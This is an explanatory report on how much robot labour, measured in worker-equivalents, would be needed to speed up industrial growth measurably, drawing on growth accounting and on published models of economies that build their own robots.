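# How much robot labour is needed before robots measurably accelerate industrial and technological progress

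## Robot labour, worker-equivalents and growth rates

Robot labour is the physical work that machines do when they sense their surroundings and act with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Factories have used such machines since the 1960s, and about 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. According to one argument, industry as a whole would grow noticeably faster, and technology would advance faster with it, once robots supplied roughly as much labour as humans now do in construction.

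Testing that argument requires distinguishing between the number of robots, the human work each one replaces, and the extra growth that follows. A large number of robots may replace very little work. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that most of the roughly 33 million wheeled robots made each year are household vacuum cleaners.

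### What counts as a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the standard definition in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). A robot is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy means that the machine can carry out its task from its own sensing, without a person intervening. ISO therefore classes a manipulator under remote control as a "robotic device" instead. The distinction matters for counting labour because in teleoperation, where a person steers the machine from a distance, that person still supplies the working hours. Teleoperation may move work to a safer or cheaper place, but it adds little labour.

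The fixed industrial arm is the oldest type of factory robot and still the most common. It is a jointed arm, usually bolted to the floor, that engineers program to weld, paint or pick up parts. It is fast and precise because the engineers also arrange everything around it so that each part arrives in the same position every time, but it can do almost nothing away from its station.

Wheeled robots find their own way through warehouses, hospitals and shops, carrying goods or cleaning floors, but most cannot handle objects. Some have an arm, and a draft ISO vocabulary lists this combination as a "mobile manipulator".

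Self-driving construction machines are excavators, bulldozers and trucks driven by a computer. idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a notice from a German science news service, reports that construction robots in general are increasingly moving from pilot projects into practice. Automating an excavator saves the labour of one driver, or perhaps two or three if the machine then also runs through the night. The labour of the large gang with shovels that it replaces should not be counted, because an ordinary excavator already does that digging.

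A humanoid has roughly human shape, reach and hands. Stairs, doors and hand tools already suit that form, so a capable humanoid could take over a wide range of jobs without anyone redesigning them for machines. Building a capable one is difficult. Sales of full-size humanoids reached only about 7,000 in 2025, and most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints another of the federation's releases.

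### Worker-equivalents

The federation's usual yardstick is "robot density", the number of robots per 10,000 employees. It counts machines, so a welding arm that runs three shifts weighs the same as one that stands idle. To compare robots with workers one needs a unit of work. A worker-equivalent is the amount of robot labour that does as much in a year as one full-time human worker:

worker-equivalents = (number of robots × hours run per year × speed relative to a human × share of the job done without help) ÷ hours a human works per year

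A million robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, a little over 16 hours a day, work 6 billion hours in total. If their speed relative to a human's, multiplied by the share of the job they do unaided, is 0.8 (for example, human speed and four fifths of the job), they deliver 4.8 billion hours of human-standard work. A full-time worker works about 1,920 hours a year (48 weeks of 40 hours), so the fleet equals 2.5 million workers.

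If the factor is instead 0.2, as half speed and a 40 per cent share would give, the same million robots deliver 1.2 billion hours, the work of 625,000 people. That figure depends on the robots' long running time. If they can run only while the human crew is on site, 1,920 hours a year, they equal 200,000 workers. The same fleet can therefore equal between 200,000 and 2.5 million workers, depending on running time, speed and share, none of which sales figures include. No national statistics office appears to publish a count of robots in worker-equivalents.

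The comparison must be with a worker who has today's tools, for the reason the excavator illustrates. The formula also assumes that when a robot does part of a job, it frees the same share of a worker's time. If a robot does 80 per cent of a job but a person must stand beside it all day to do the other 20 per cent, it saves no labour. It saves labour only when one person can look after several robots, or can do something else until the robot needs help. The time people spend repairing and supervising the fleet must also be subtracted from the total.

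### Level, growth rate and the pace of invention

"Faster progress" can mean that an economy produces more, that its production grows at a higher rate, or that people invent things sooner. One can easily happen without the others.

Suppose a country installs robots over five years until its output is 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and then stops adding to the fleet. Annual growth runs about one percentage point above normal during those five years and then returns to normal, though the country stays richer. For growth to stay higher, the fleet has to keep expanding relative to the whole workforce, or something else has to speed up.

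Lasting differences in growth rates compound, so they change how long output takes to double. Output in the US private nonfarm business sector, which is most of the economy outside government and farming, grew an average of 2.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual productivity release, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). At that rate, output doubles in about 24 years. If growth were one percentage point higher, it would double in about 18 years.

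The rate of invention can change independently of both. A country could double its output without any new ideas by building more copies of its existing factories. Laboratories could also start producing better designs years before anyone builds enough of them to affect national output.

Construction affects all three because later output depends on the factories, power plants and laboratories it builds. A new product line adds no output until its building is finished and the equipment inside works. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, though 6 to 9 months is possible, and two years or more in most Western countries. They argue that output cannot rise far above its existing trend until these factories are built.

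Doubling construction output can more than double the growth rate of the stock of structures, because some construction only replaces what wears out. If builders add structures worth 3 per cent of the existing stock each year and 2 per cent decays, the stock grows by 1 per cent a year, close to the 0.9 per cent that BLS reports for American business structures between 2019 and 2024. If robots doubled the builders' output, the stock would grow by 4 per cent a year. Growth would then slow as the larger stock needed more replacement, unless construction kept expanding. Invention also depends on construction for laboratories, test sites, computing centres and the electricity they use.

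### Growth accounting

Economists split growth among its sources with a simple rule: an input's contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. The reasoning is that firms go on hiring until the last hour of work brings in about what it costs. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, then 1 per cent more labour should add about 0.6 per cent to output. With two inputs,

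output growth = labour share × labour growth + capital share × capital growth + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain. In 2025 American business output grew 2.6 per cent. Labour input, which combines hours with the skill mix of the workforce, grew 1.1 per cent, and capital input grew 2.7 per cent. BLS weights the two by their shares of cost and gets combined input growth of 1.7 per cent, which implies a weight of about 0.6 on labour. TFP grew 0.8 per cent, which differs from 2.6 minus 1.7 because of rounding.

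The same rule gives a first idea of how much robot labour would matter, provided that robots are good substitutes for workers across the whole economy. Raising output growth by one percentage point requires labour to grow faster by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 points a year. US labour input growth slowed by that much, from 2.2 per cent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007. That slowdown alone took about a point off output growth, which fell from 4.0 to 2.8 per cent.

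For every 100 million human workers, the extra percentage point of growth therefore requires a net addition of about 1.7 million worker-equivalents a year. That is about 670,000 robots with the factor of 0.8, or 2.7 million with the factor of 0.2. The lower figure is somewhat more than the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

Fast growth in the robot fleet adds little to output growth while the fleet is small. When robots do 0.1 per cent of all work, doubling their number within a year adds 0.1 per cent to total labour and 0.06 percentage points to output growth. When they do 1 per cent of all work, the same doubling adds 0.6 points. Robot numbers could therefore double every year for a long time with no visible effect on the economy, and then have a large effect within a few more doublings.

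Official statisticians class robots as equipment, and therefore as capital, and count only people's hours as labour. If robots did more of the work, the published figures would show more capital, higher output per human hour and, where the robots produced more than expected from their cost, higher total factor productivity (TFP).

The rule also describes only small changes to the current economy, so it cannot show how much construction much faster growth would need. Structures accounted for only two or three tenths of a percentage point of the 2.7 per cent growth in American capital input in 2024, while software and research accounted for far more. Whether the economy could grow several times faster without more buildings depends on how far other things can replace them, which cost shares do not measure.

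### What "measurably" requires

An acceleration is measurable if it stands out from the normal variation in the statistics, which is large. US total factor productivity grew by 3.9 per cent in 2021, fell by 1.1 per cent in 2022, and grew by 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 per cent in the next three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Quarterly figures vary even more. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.7 per cent in the fourth, Quartz reported.

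The figures also change after publication. That fourth-quarter number first appeared as 1.4 per cent. Such revisions averaged 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates of quarterly GDP growth from 2000 to 2024, according to BEA (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. Statisticians also revised their estimate of annual TFP growth in private business for 2024, from 1.3 per cent to 1.5 in a correction by BLS (2025), and then to 1.6 in the next annual release. In 2023, GDP measured by spending and GDP measured by income differed by 1.2 per cent of GDP, though in principle they should be equal, according to BEA's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP*.

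The size of this noise gives a rough estimate of how many years of data it would take to confirm a rise in growth. The five TFP figures for 2021 to 2025 have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of about 1.8 points. Averaging over several years divides the noise by the square root of the number of years. If a rise must be twice as large as the remaining noise to count as confirmed, a one-point rise in growth would take 13 years of data to confirm, but a three-point rise would take only two. The swings after the pandemic inflate the standard deviation. If it is nearer one point in normal times, a one-point rise would take four years to confirm and a half-point rise would take 16.

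A reasonable threshold for measurable acceleration is a rise of at least one percentage point in the annual growth of output or productivity that lasts about five years. A much smaller or shorter rise could be real but not show up in the national figures.

An extra percentage point of annual growth would not prove that robots caused it. American business output grew 2.7 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025, so one more point would bring growth to 3.7 per cent, still below the pace of the 1990s. Evidence that robots were the cause would have to come from the industries where they work, for example from whether construction firms with robots build more per human hour than firms without them.

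Faster invention would be even harder to detect. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the usual proxy, but it also reflects economies of scale, better organisation and the movement of resources between industries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of annual TFP growth to business research and development. If robots in laboratories doubled that contribution, the gain would be no bigger than the first revision to the 2024 figure, and confirming it would take a century of data even assuming the lower noise level. Direct measures are more promising, such as the time from a design to a working prototype, or the rate at which the cost of a particular technology falls.

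## Theory: why robots might have to match human labour in construction

Robots might have to match the human workforce in construction before industry speeds up, because builders already supply so much labour that a small addition would barely change the total. The closest published statement of this idea is in the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that roughly estimates how fast factories could produce humanoid robots. One reader objected that the estimates left out the work robots could do building more robot factories. The reply was that robot workers probably wouldn't make much difference at first, because "there's already a large pool of human workers", though running day and night might bring some gain, and that robots would matter more later, when firms could no longer hire enough people. Nobody appears to have published a full derivation,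 but it is short. Let H be the number of human construction workers and R the amount of robot labour in construction, in worker-equivalents.

1. New factories, power plants and laboratories go up at a pace proportional to the labour that builds them.
2. That labour is H + R, since a worker-equivalent by definition does as much work as one person.
3. Robots therefore multiply the pace by (H + R) ÷ H, which equals 1 + R/H.

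If robots equal 1 per cent of the human workforce, the pace rises by 1 per cent, and a building programme that would have taken ten years finishes about five weeks early. At 10 per cent it finishes 11 months early. It finishes in five years only at parity, when R equals H.

Economists have used the sum H + R for some time. A 2020 commentary in The Japan Times calls robots that fit this sum "additive", because they add to the labour force rather than multiply what each person can do. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, writes output as Y = F(K, R + H), where K is the stock of conventional machines. Hoon traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1988 imagined a machine that could do "exactly the work of one man".

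Step 1 leaves out the other way to build faster, raising output per worker. The industry's record partly supports this omission. Construction productivity grew only 0.4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2022, against 3.0 per cent in manufacturing, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*. At that rate, output per worker takes more than 170 years to double, so such an industry expands mostly by hiring more people.

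### Labour is not the only input

Doubling a crew will not halve the time it takes to finish a building if there is still only one crane and the same deliveries of steel. A simple model of this makes output proportional to (H + R)^a, where a is the percentage gain in output from 1 per cent more labour. The derivation above used a = 1. If everything else stays fixed, labour's share of income is a reasonable first guess for a.

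| Robot labour relative to human labour (R/H) | Gain in output if a = 0.5 | Gain in output if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 41% | 100% |

When labour's weight, a, is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, so robots would have to do three times as much work as the human workforce. If a is about 0.6, as in the American business sector, they would have to do 2.2 times as much. By this calculation, matching human labour would not be enough to double the pace.

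The right value of a depends on whether the other inputs can grow too. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer, points out that capital goods are largely the product of labour, some of it several steps up the supply chain. An MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, in large part because making its magnet takes specialised equipment, which is expensive because skilled workers make it in small quantities. Cranes and steel beams have their own supply chains. If robots work at every stage, the supply of cranes and beams grows with the number of builders, and a moves towards 1. But H then has to include the miners, steelworkers and machinists as well, so parity means matching a much larger workforce.

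Night work also raises *a*. A second shift of robots can use the crane that the day shift leaves idle, so labour and equipment use rise together. This works for only one or two extra shifts, until the equipment runs all day.

In Hoon's model, all other capital adjusts freely. Owners convert conventional machines into robots, or the reverse, until both earn the same return. This fixes the ratio of machines to total labour, so output equals R + H multiplied by a constant, and a equals 1. Hoon acknowledges that factory buildings and other structures, which are what construction produces, cannot be converted in this way and take time to install.

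*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that the contribution of capital other than robots can be very large. In its model, robots and people compete to supply labour services, which are combined with traditional capital (buildings and ordinary machines). More robots make traditional capital more productive, so owners invest in more of it, which in turn raises the return on robots. At the start, human labour accounts for 61 per cent of costs, traditional capital for 35 per cent and robots for 4 per cent.

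In one scenario, the productivity of each robot triples. Output eventually rises by 71 per cent if the stock of traditional capital can grow, but by only 21 per cent if it cannot. In another, robots are much closer substitutes for people, and their productivity rises by only 30 per cent. Output rises by 202 per cent if traditional capital can grow and by 12 per cent if it cannot.

The model's parameters also limit how much labour alone can raise output. With traditional capital fixed, doubling labour services raises output by 48 per cent. Doubling output takes 4.3 times the labour services, and no amount of labour can triple it. For construction, this suggests that *a* is near a half in the first years and rises towards 1 as robots help to build the plants that make the missing materials and equipment.

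### Work that stays closed to robots

Suppose that a fraction q of construction work still needs humans, that every project needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, and that people can switch tasks. As robots arrive, people move from jobs that robots can do to jobs that robots cannot do. Once everyone has moved, all H people are doing a fraction q of the work, so the total amount of work cannot exceed H/q, however many robots are added.

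Total work is therefore H + R up to a cap of H/q, which it reaches when R/H equals (1 − q)/q. If q is one tenth, the cap is ten times the original output, and reaching it takes robot labour equal to nine times human labour. If q is four fifths, the cap is 1.25 times the original output, and reaching it takes robot labour equal to a quarter of human labour. When robot labour equals human labour, total work doubles to 2H unless q is greater than one half, which puts the cap below 2H.

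Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), a series of essays on what would follow if machines could replace human labour, allows a rough estimate of q. Binder worked out which occupations an economy would need if it did little except make more machines, then sorted their tasks by what it would take to automate them. Of these tasks, 33 per cent require movement and manual dexterity, 8 per cent consist of looking at or measuring something, and 6 per cent consist of operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines. The rest, a little over half, are tasks that a person could do remotely or that such an economy could drop.

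If software and machines took over everything except the dexterous work, q would be about one third. The cap would be three times the original output, and parity would be well below that. If robots took over all the physical work but people kept the paperwork and coordination, q could be slightly more than one half, and the cap would be just under twice the original output. Software could remove that limit without any more robots. These shares are for heavy industry as a whole, and building sites presumably have less desk work and more manual work.

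Automating part of the manual work would also raise the cap. Half of this work takes place in factories, 32 per cent takes place outdoors, and 18 per cent is maintenance and repair. Binder considers the factory work the easiest to automate. If only the outdoor and repair work still needed people, q would be about one sixth and the cap would be six times the original output.

The human time that the closed tasks take up matters more than the amount of work in them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee argues that robots may do 99 per cent of many jobs but still need a person there for the last 1 per cent. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. If one person has to wait there all day beside robots that do the work of four people, q is one quarter, however little that person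 does. If people could travel instantly between sites, q would be 0.01 and the cap would hardly matter.

Switching can also fail, because a bricklayer cannot become an electrician in a week. If only a share s of the workers whom robots replace can move to the closed tasks, the cap falls to H × [1 + s(1 − q)/q]. With q at one third and s at one half, the cap is 2H. If nobody can switch, robots put people out of work without raising output.

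Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, because builders can change a design to use less of whatever is scarce, for example by having a factory assemble the pipework. Berg and colleagues use a weaker assumption in their second model, where about half of human labour goes to tasks that robots cannot do and people move freely between tasks. Robots still add to output in this model, but tripling their productivity raises it by 45 per cent in the long run, compared with 71 per cent when robots can do everything.

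### Concentrating robots in a bottleneck

Firms need not spread robots evenly across all construction. If a shortage in one small sector holds back everything else, they can put robots there first. Chip plants and robot factories are the obvious candidates. To match human labour in a sector with 100,000 workers, robots would have to do the work of 100,000 people, a thousandth of what matching a workforce of 100 million would require.

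Whether this works depends on what causes the shortage. Lee asks whether chip plants would run much faster without their human staff, and suspects that most of their routine tasks are already automatic. The remaining staff repair machines and hold knowledge that is hard to write down. In the terms used above, a is small. If it were 0.2, doubling the labour in a plant would raise its output by only 15 per cent. Robots can easily reach parity in a plant with few workers relative to its equipment, but parity there may achieve little because the plant depends so little on labour.

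Cotra replies that building more chip plants would bring a larger gain, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. This also requires construction, but on far fewer sites than the industry as a whole, so a robot workforce too small to affect construction overall could double the labour on those sites.

When one bottleneck is removed, another limits growth. If chip output could double but the electricity supply for new computing centres could grow by only 20 per cent, the number of chips in use would rise by about 20 per cent. Robot factories face the same difficulty. *How quickly could robots scale up* mentions a suggestion that the batteries for a billion humanoids a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. Lithium mines would then need robots too, and so would the power plants and roads that serve them.

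Concentration can therefore produce an early burst of growth with few robots, but sustaining that growth requires more and more of the industrial workforce. Binder's calculation illustrates how broad that workforce is, since an economy devoted to reproducing itself needs a lot of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers. Robot factories are a special case because their output adds to R everywhere else. This feedback is central to Binder's models and to several that Trammell and Korinek survey in *Economic growth under transformative AI*.

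### Faster growth long before parity

Parity marks a doubling of the building pace. Statistics could register a much smaller change, so robots may speed up growth measurably while they are still a small part of the workforce. If the number of human workers stays constant,

growth of total labour = R/(H + R) × growth rate of R

If a robot workforce supplies 3 per cent of all labour and doubles within a year, it adds 3 per cent to total labour by the end of that year. At the start of the year, it adds to total labour at an annual rate of about 2 per cent, because doubling in a year through steady growth requires a continuous growth rate of 69 per cent. Adding two to three percentage points to annual labour growth is a large increase in an industry where productivity has grown by 0.4 per cent a year. Even if a is 0.5, output growth rises by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

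The share of labour that robots must supply to add one percentage point a year to a sector's output growth depends on how fast their number is growing:

| Yearly growth of robot labour | Share of total labour needed if a = 1 | Share of total labour needed if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 2% |

If robot labour doubles every year, it reaches parity with human labour soon after its effect becomes visible. In a workforce of 97 people and 3 worker-equivalents of robots, total labour would grow by 3 per cent in the first year, then by 6, 11, 20 and 33 per cent. After five years, robots would do the work of 96 people, almost matching the human workforce. If robot labour grew by 10 per cent a year instead, reaching parity would take more than 36 years. For roughly the first dozen of those years, robots would add less than a percentage point a year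 to growth, even if a equals 1.

Robots can also speed up growth in the stock of structures without matching human labour. In the earlier example, builders add 3 per cent to the stock each year and 2 per cent wears out, so building a third more would double net growth from 1 to 2 per cent. That would take robots equal to a third of the human workforce if a is 1, or 78 per cent if a is 0.5.

All these percentages refer to the sector where the robots work. If construction produces a twentieth of a country's output, three extra percentage points of growth in construction directly add only 0.15 points to national growth. The wider effect comes later, when the new factories and power plants start to produce. An early acceleration would therefore appear in the construction industry's figures well before it was noticeable in GDP.

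### Growth models with robots as workers

None of the published models that add robots to human labour has a threshold at the point where robot labour equals human labour (R = H). In Hoon's model, output is proportional to total labour, so it grows at R/(H + R) times the growth rate of R. Without robots or new inventions, growth in the model eventually stops, because each added machine is less useful when the number of workers is fixed. Robots remove that limit, so consumption can grow indefinitely, but wages drop when the robots arrive and never recover, and the human share of income shrinks towards zero. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) derive the same decline in labour's share from a set of conditions, including one on the self-replication of robot services.

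Prettner (2019), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, also found that growth could continue forever without technical progress. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, replied that Prettner's main findings are invalid because the model doesn't require robots and traditional capital to earn the same return, as they must when savers can hold either. This objection concerns how many robots investors would choose to build, not whether H and R can be added together.

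The sum assumes that robots and people are perfect substitutes wherever robots can work, which is open to doubt. Economists measure how easily firms can exchange one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. Berg and colleagues know of no direct statistical estimate for robots and labour. Calibrations to historical data on information technology give values between about 2 and 3.3, though Berg and colleagues expect newer machines to substitute for people more easily. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also argues for a finite elasticity, citing evidence that automation has often left demand for labour in other tasks stable or rising.

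In the scenario where robot productivity triples, which assumes an elasticity of 2.5, the number of robots also grows almost ninefold, so robot services increase about 27 times. Valued at their original price, these services then amount to 1.7 times the human labour. If robots and people were perfect substitutes, that much robot labour, with traditional capital growing in step, would raise output by about 158 per cent. In the model, output rises by only 71 per cent because robots become less useful as they take on work that suits them less well.

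With an infinite elasticity, Berg and colleagues find the same endless growth as Hoon, and wages end up 13.4 per cent lower. However, their "robots" include computers, software and networks, so the starting cost share of 4 per cent is not a good estimate of how much physical robots do today.

Other models focus on the range of tasks that machines can do instead of the number of robots. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), output grows through capital accumulation and the productivity gained from automating more tasks. On this view, a small number of robots that began automating a previously manual trade could matter more than many additional robots doing work that machines already do.

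The parity argument also adds R to H without accounting for the resources needed to make robots. When robot productivity triples in the model of Berg and colleagues, investors put so much money into robots that the stock of traditional capital, meaning buildings and ordinary machines, shrinks by 4 per cent over the first five years. It does not pass its original level until the fourteenth year, although total output rises throughout.

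## Models of an economy that builds its own robots

Firms that buy robots today have less money to spend on cranes or buildings. This trade-off eases once robots can build more robots and the mines, factories and power plants that robot production needs. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, labour is probably the only important input that an economy cannot now expand just by spending more. Machines and buildings can grow in step with output, but the workforce grows only as fast as the population. If machines also supply the labour, all the output that people do not consume can go into building more machines, and growth compounds.

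In *The AI industrial explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates from official industrial data that the output of an economy that builds its own robots could double about once a year, compared with once in 24 years for American business today. The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do all the work that people do, without estimating how likely that is. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right to doubt this assumption.

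### The fastest growth that present methods allow

The estimate uses input-output tables, official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

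To illustrate the method, suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output requires 70 cents' worth of capital (buildings and machines), uses up 50 cents' worth of materials and energy, and wears out 8 cents' worth of the capital. If nobody consumes anything, 42 cents are left for new capital. The capital stock then grows at a rate of 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6 a year. Output grows at the same rate, doubling in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

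With many products, the same accounting has to hold for each of them:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock made of that product

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest growth rate g that satisfies all these equations, and the mix of industries that achieves it. In any other mix, some industries produce more than the rest can use while others produce too little.

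For the United States, Binder finds a maximum g of 0.61 a year if labour is free and plants keep their current running hours. The next step adds the cost of a $30,000 humanoid that works almost without a break, and of the computers that control it. At $30 an hour, the humanoid's work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Later steps account for more expensive mining and energy, construction delays, and households consuming part of the output.

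| Assumptions, added one after another | Doubling time at present running hours (years) | Doubling time with plants staffed round the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New capital takes time to build | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Households consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The yearly doubling therefore describes an economy that reinvests everything. If some output is consumed, a doubling time of two to three years is more realistic, even on Binder's assumptions. Growth would still be about ten times as fast as now, mainly because the present economy consumes about four fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. Extra factories would be of little use today because there would be nobody to work in them.

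Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because present methods suit human workers at human wages. A factory without people, for example, would not need offices or canteens. In Binder's series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present running hours, although Binder writes in the summary that it would make no significant difference to growth.

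In Binder's model, a less productive robot has the same effect as a more expensive one, because both raise the cost of each unit of labour. Its robot works 8,760 hours a year at human speed, which makes it worth more than four full-time workers. A robot that runs 6,000 hours a year at half speed and can do 40 per cent of the job is worth about 0.6 of a worker, so at the same price each unit of its labour costs about seven times as much. People would also have to do the other 60 per cent of the job, but an autonomous sector has no human workers by definition.

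People may still have to do some tasks for a long time. Binder replies that if they had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. This is the cap of H/q from the simple construction model, with q at one twentieth, and it allows more than four doublings. If robots could do no dexterous work, the cap would be three times present output, which allows fewer than two doublings. Binder's reply is convincing if few tasks are left for people, but much weaker if robots remain bad at dexterous work.

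### The switch from today's economy

An economy cannot start growing at the maximum rate straight away, because the automated factories do not yet exist. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, first treats this problem with a simple model. Investors divert a fraction f of existing output, Y, into a new autonomous sector with capital K. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so

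dK/dt = gK + fY

If K starts at zero and Y stays constant, the solution is

K = (fY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the autonomous sector produces as much as the old economy. This requires K = vY, where v is the amount of capital behind each dollar of yearly output. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

About 13 per cent of US GDP goes into private physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. Binder takes this share as a rough upper limit for f. At that limit, output doubles in about five years. If investors divert only 0.1 per cent of output, doubling takes about twelve. Setting g at 0.6 and v at 3 gives similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

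Setting v at 3 is a cautious assumption. A sector that grows at a rate of 0.6 a year by reinvesting its own net output must produce 60 cents of net output a year for every dollar of capital, so its ratio of capital to annual net output, v, is about 1.7. Using 1.7 instead of 3 would bring the doubling forward by about a year in both cases.

At the doubling point, half of all output comes from a sector without human workers. Robots and computers then do about as much work as people across the whole economy, provided the new sector uses about as much labour per dollar of output as the old one.

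Construction reaches parity sooner, because an economy that grows this fast builds far more. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction makes up 19.5 per cent of output, compared with 4.7 per cent in the United States now. An autonomous sector with that mix would build as much as the whole existing construction industry once its total output reached 24 per cent of Y. Since the model keeps present building methods, it would by then also use as much labour. A rise of one percentage point in the growth of total output comes earlier still:

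| Share of output diverted (f) | Growth is one point higher after | Parity in construction after | Parity in the whole economy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | no time | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 1.8 years | 6.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 5.7 years | 10.1 years | 12.5 years |

In the two lower rows, growth has risen by one percentage point when the autonomous sector produces only 1 to 2 per cent of total output and construction parity is still more than four years away. The top row is unrealistic because new capital in the model produces at once, and the model omits the damage to the old economy if nobody replaces its worn-out machines.

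Because f appears inside a logarithm, cutting it from 13 per cent to 0.1 per cent delays the doubling by only eight years. This supports Binder's reply to the objection that firms adopt new technology slowly. Binder argues that slow adoption postpones the boom but does not prevent it. The growth rate g matters more. If g were 0.3 instead of 0.6, with v unchanged, the doubling at f = 0.1 per cent would take almost 23 years.

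Regulation that limits who may start building robots lowers f, and regulation that adds a year of permits to every new factory lowers g for as long as it is in force. Binder mainly considers outright bans and argues that they would fail, because any state or country that allowed robots would grow rich and powerful. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, agree that holding AI back would generally take lasting worldwide coordination. They still count regulation among the main reasons to doubt explosive growth, and ordinary planning rules already slow construction without such coordination.

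### Energy and heavy capital as the limits

Binder's more detailed model divides the American economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner chooses where to invest, each sector can produce only as much as its installed capital allows, and households keep their present level of consumption. Binder finds that the output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mostly electricity, take the longest because the industry is already large and power plants need a great deal of capital.

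Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size:

| Output of utilities | Years at present running hours | Years with plants staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling is the slowest because the economy has to change its mix of industries. At current running hours, the second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third takes 1.5 years.

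The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, close to when energy output doubles at present running hours. With plants staffed round the clock, the robot count reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. If each robot did the work of 4.4 people, as Binder's cost figures imply, 20 million robots would do the work of 88 million full-time workers, more than half of the American labour force.

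Even so, making robots takes up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, against 17.1 per cent for other machinery. If robots and computers cost nothing, energy output would double in 4.1 years instead of 4.3. Power plants, metals, machinery and buildings limit growth much more than the supply of robots does.

Those timings assume that new capital starts to produce as soon as investors pay for it. In the round-the-clock case, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years instead of 2.4 if there is an average delay of half a year and households consume at least half of output. With a delay of one year and 30 per cent of output invested, it takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Converting old buildings and machines to new uses saves a few months at most, because people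 still need most of them and much of the rest is housing.

Delays of six to twelve months look optimistic for electricity, the sector that sets the pace. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that new power plants typically take several years and high-voltage lines seven to ten years or more. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive.

Some of that time goes on permits and lawsuits, and some on waiting for manufacturers to clear their backlog of orders. New factories would shorten the wait for manufacturers, but any delay that remains slows growth in the model. With half of output invested, each extra year of delay adds about 3.2 years to the first doubling. Binder tested delays only up to one year, but if the same relation held for longer ones, an average delay of two years would mean that the first doubling took about nine years.

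Metals are a smaller obstacle. As the economy doubles repeatedly and the best ores run out, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne. Mining is such a small industry that this and similar changes for other metals lower g by only about 0.02. Oil is a harder problem, since building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves.

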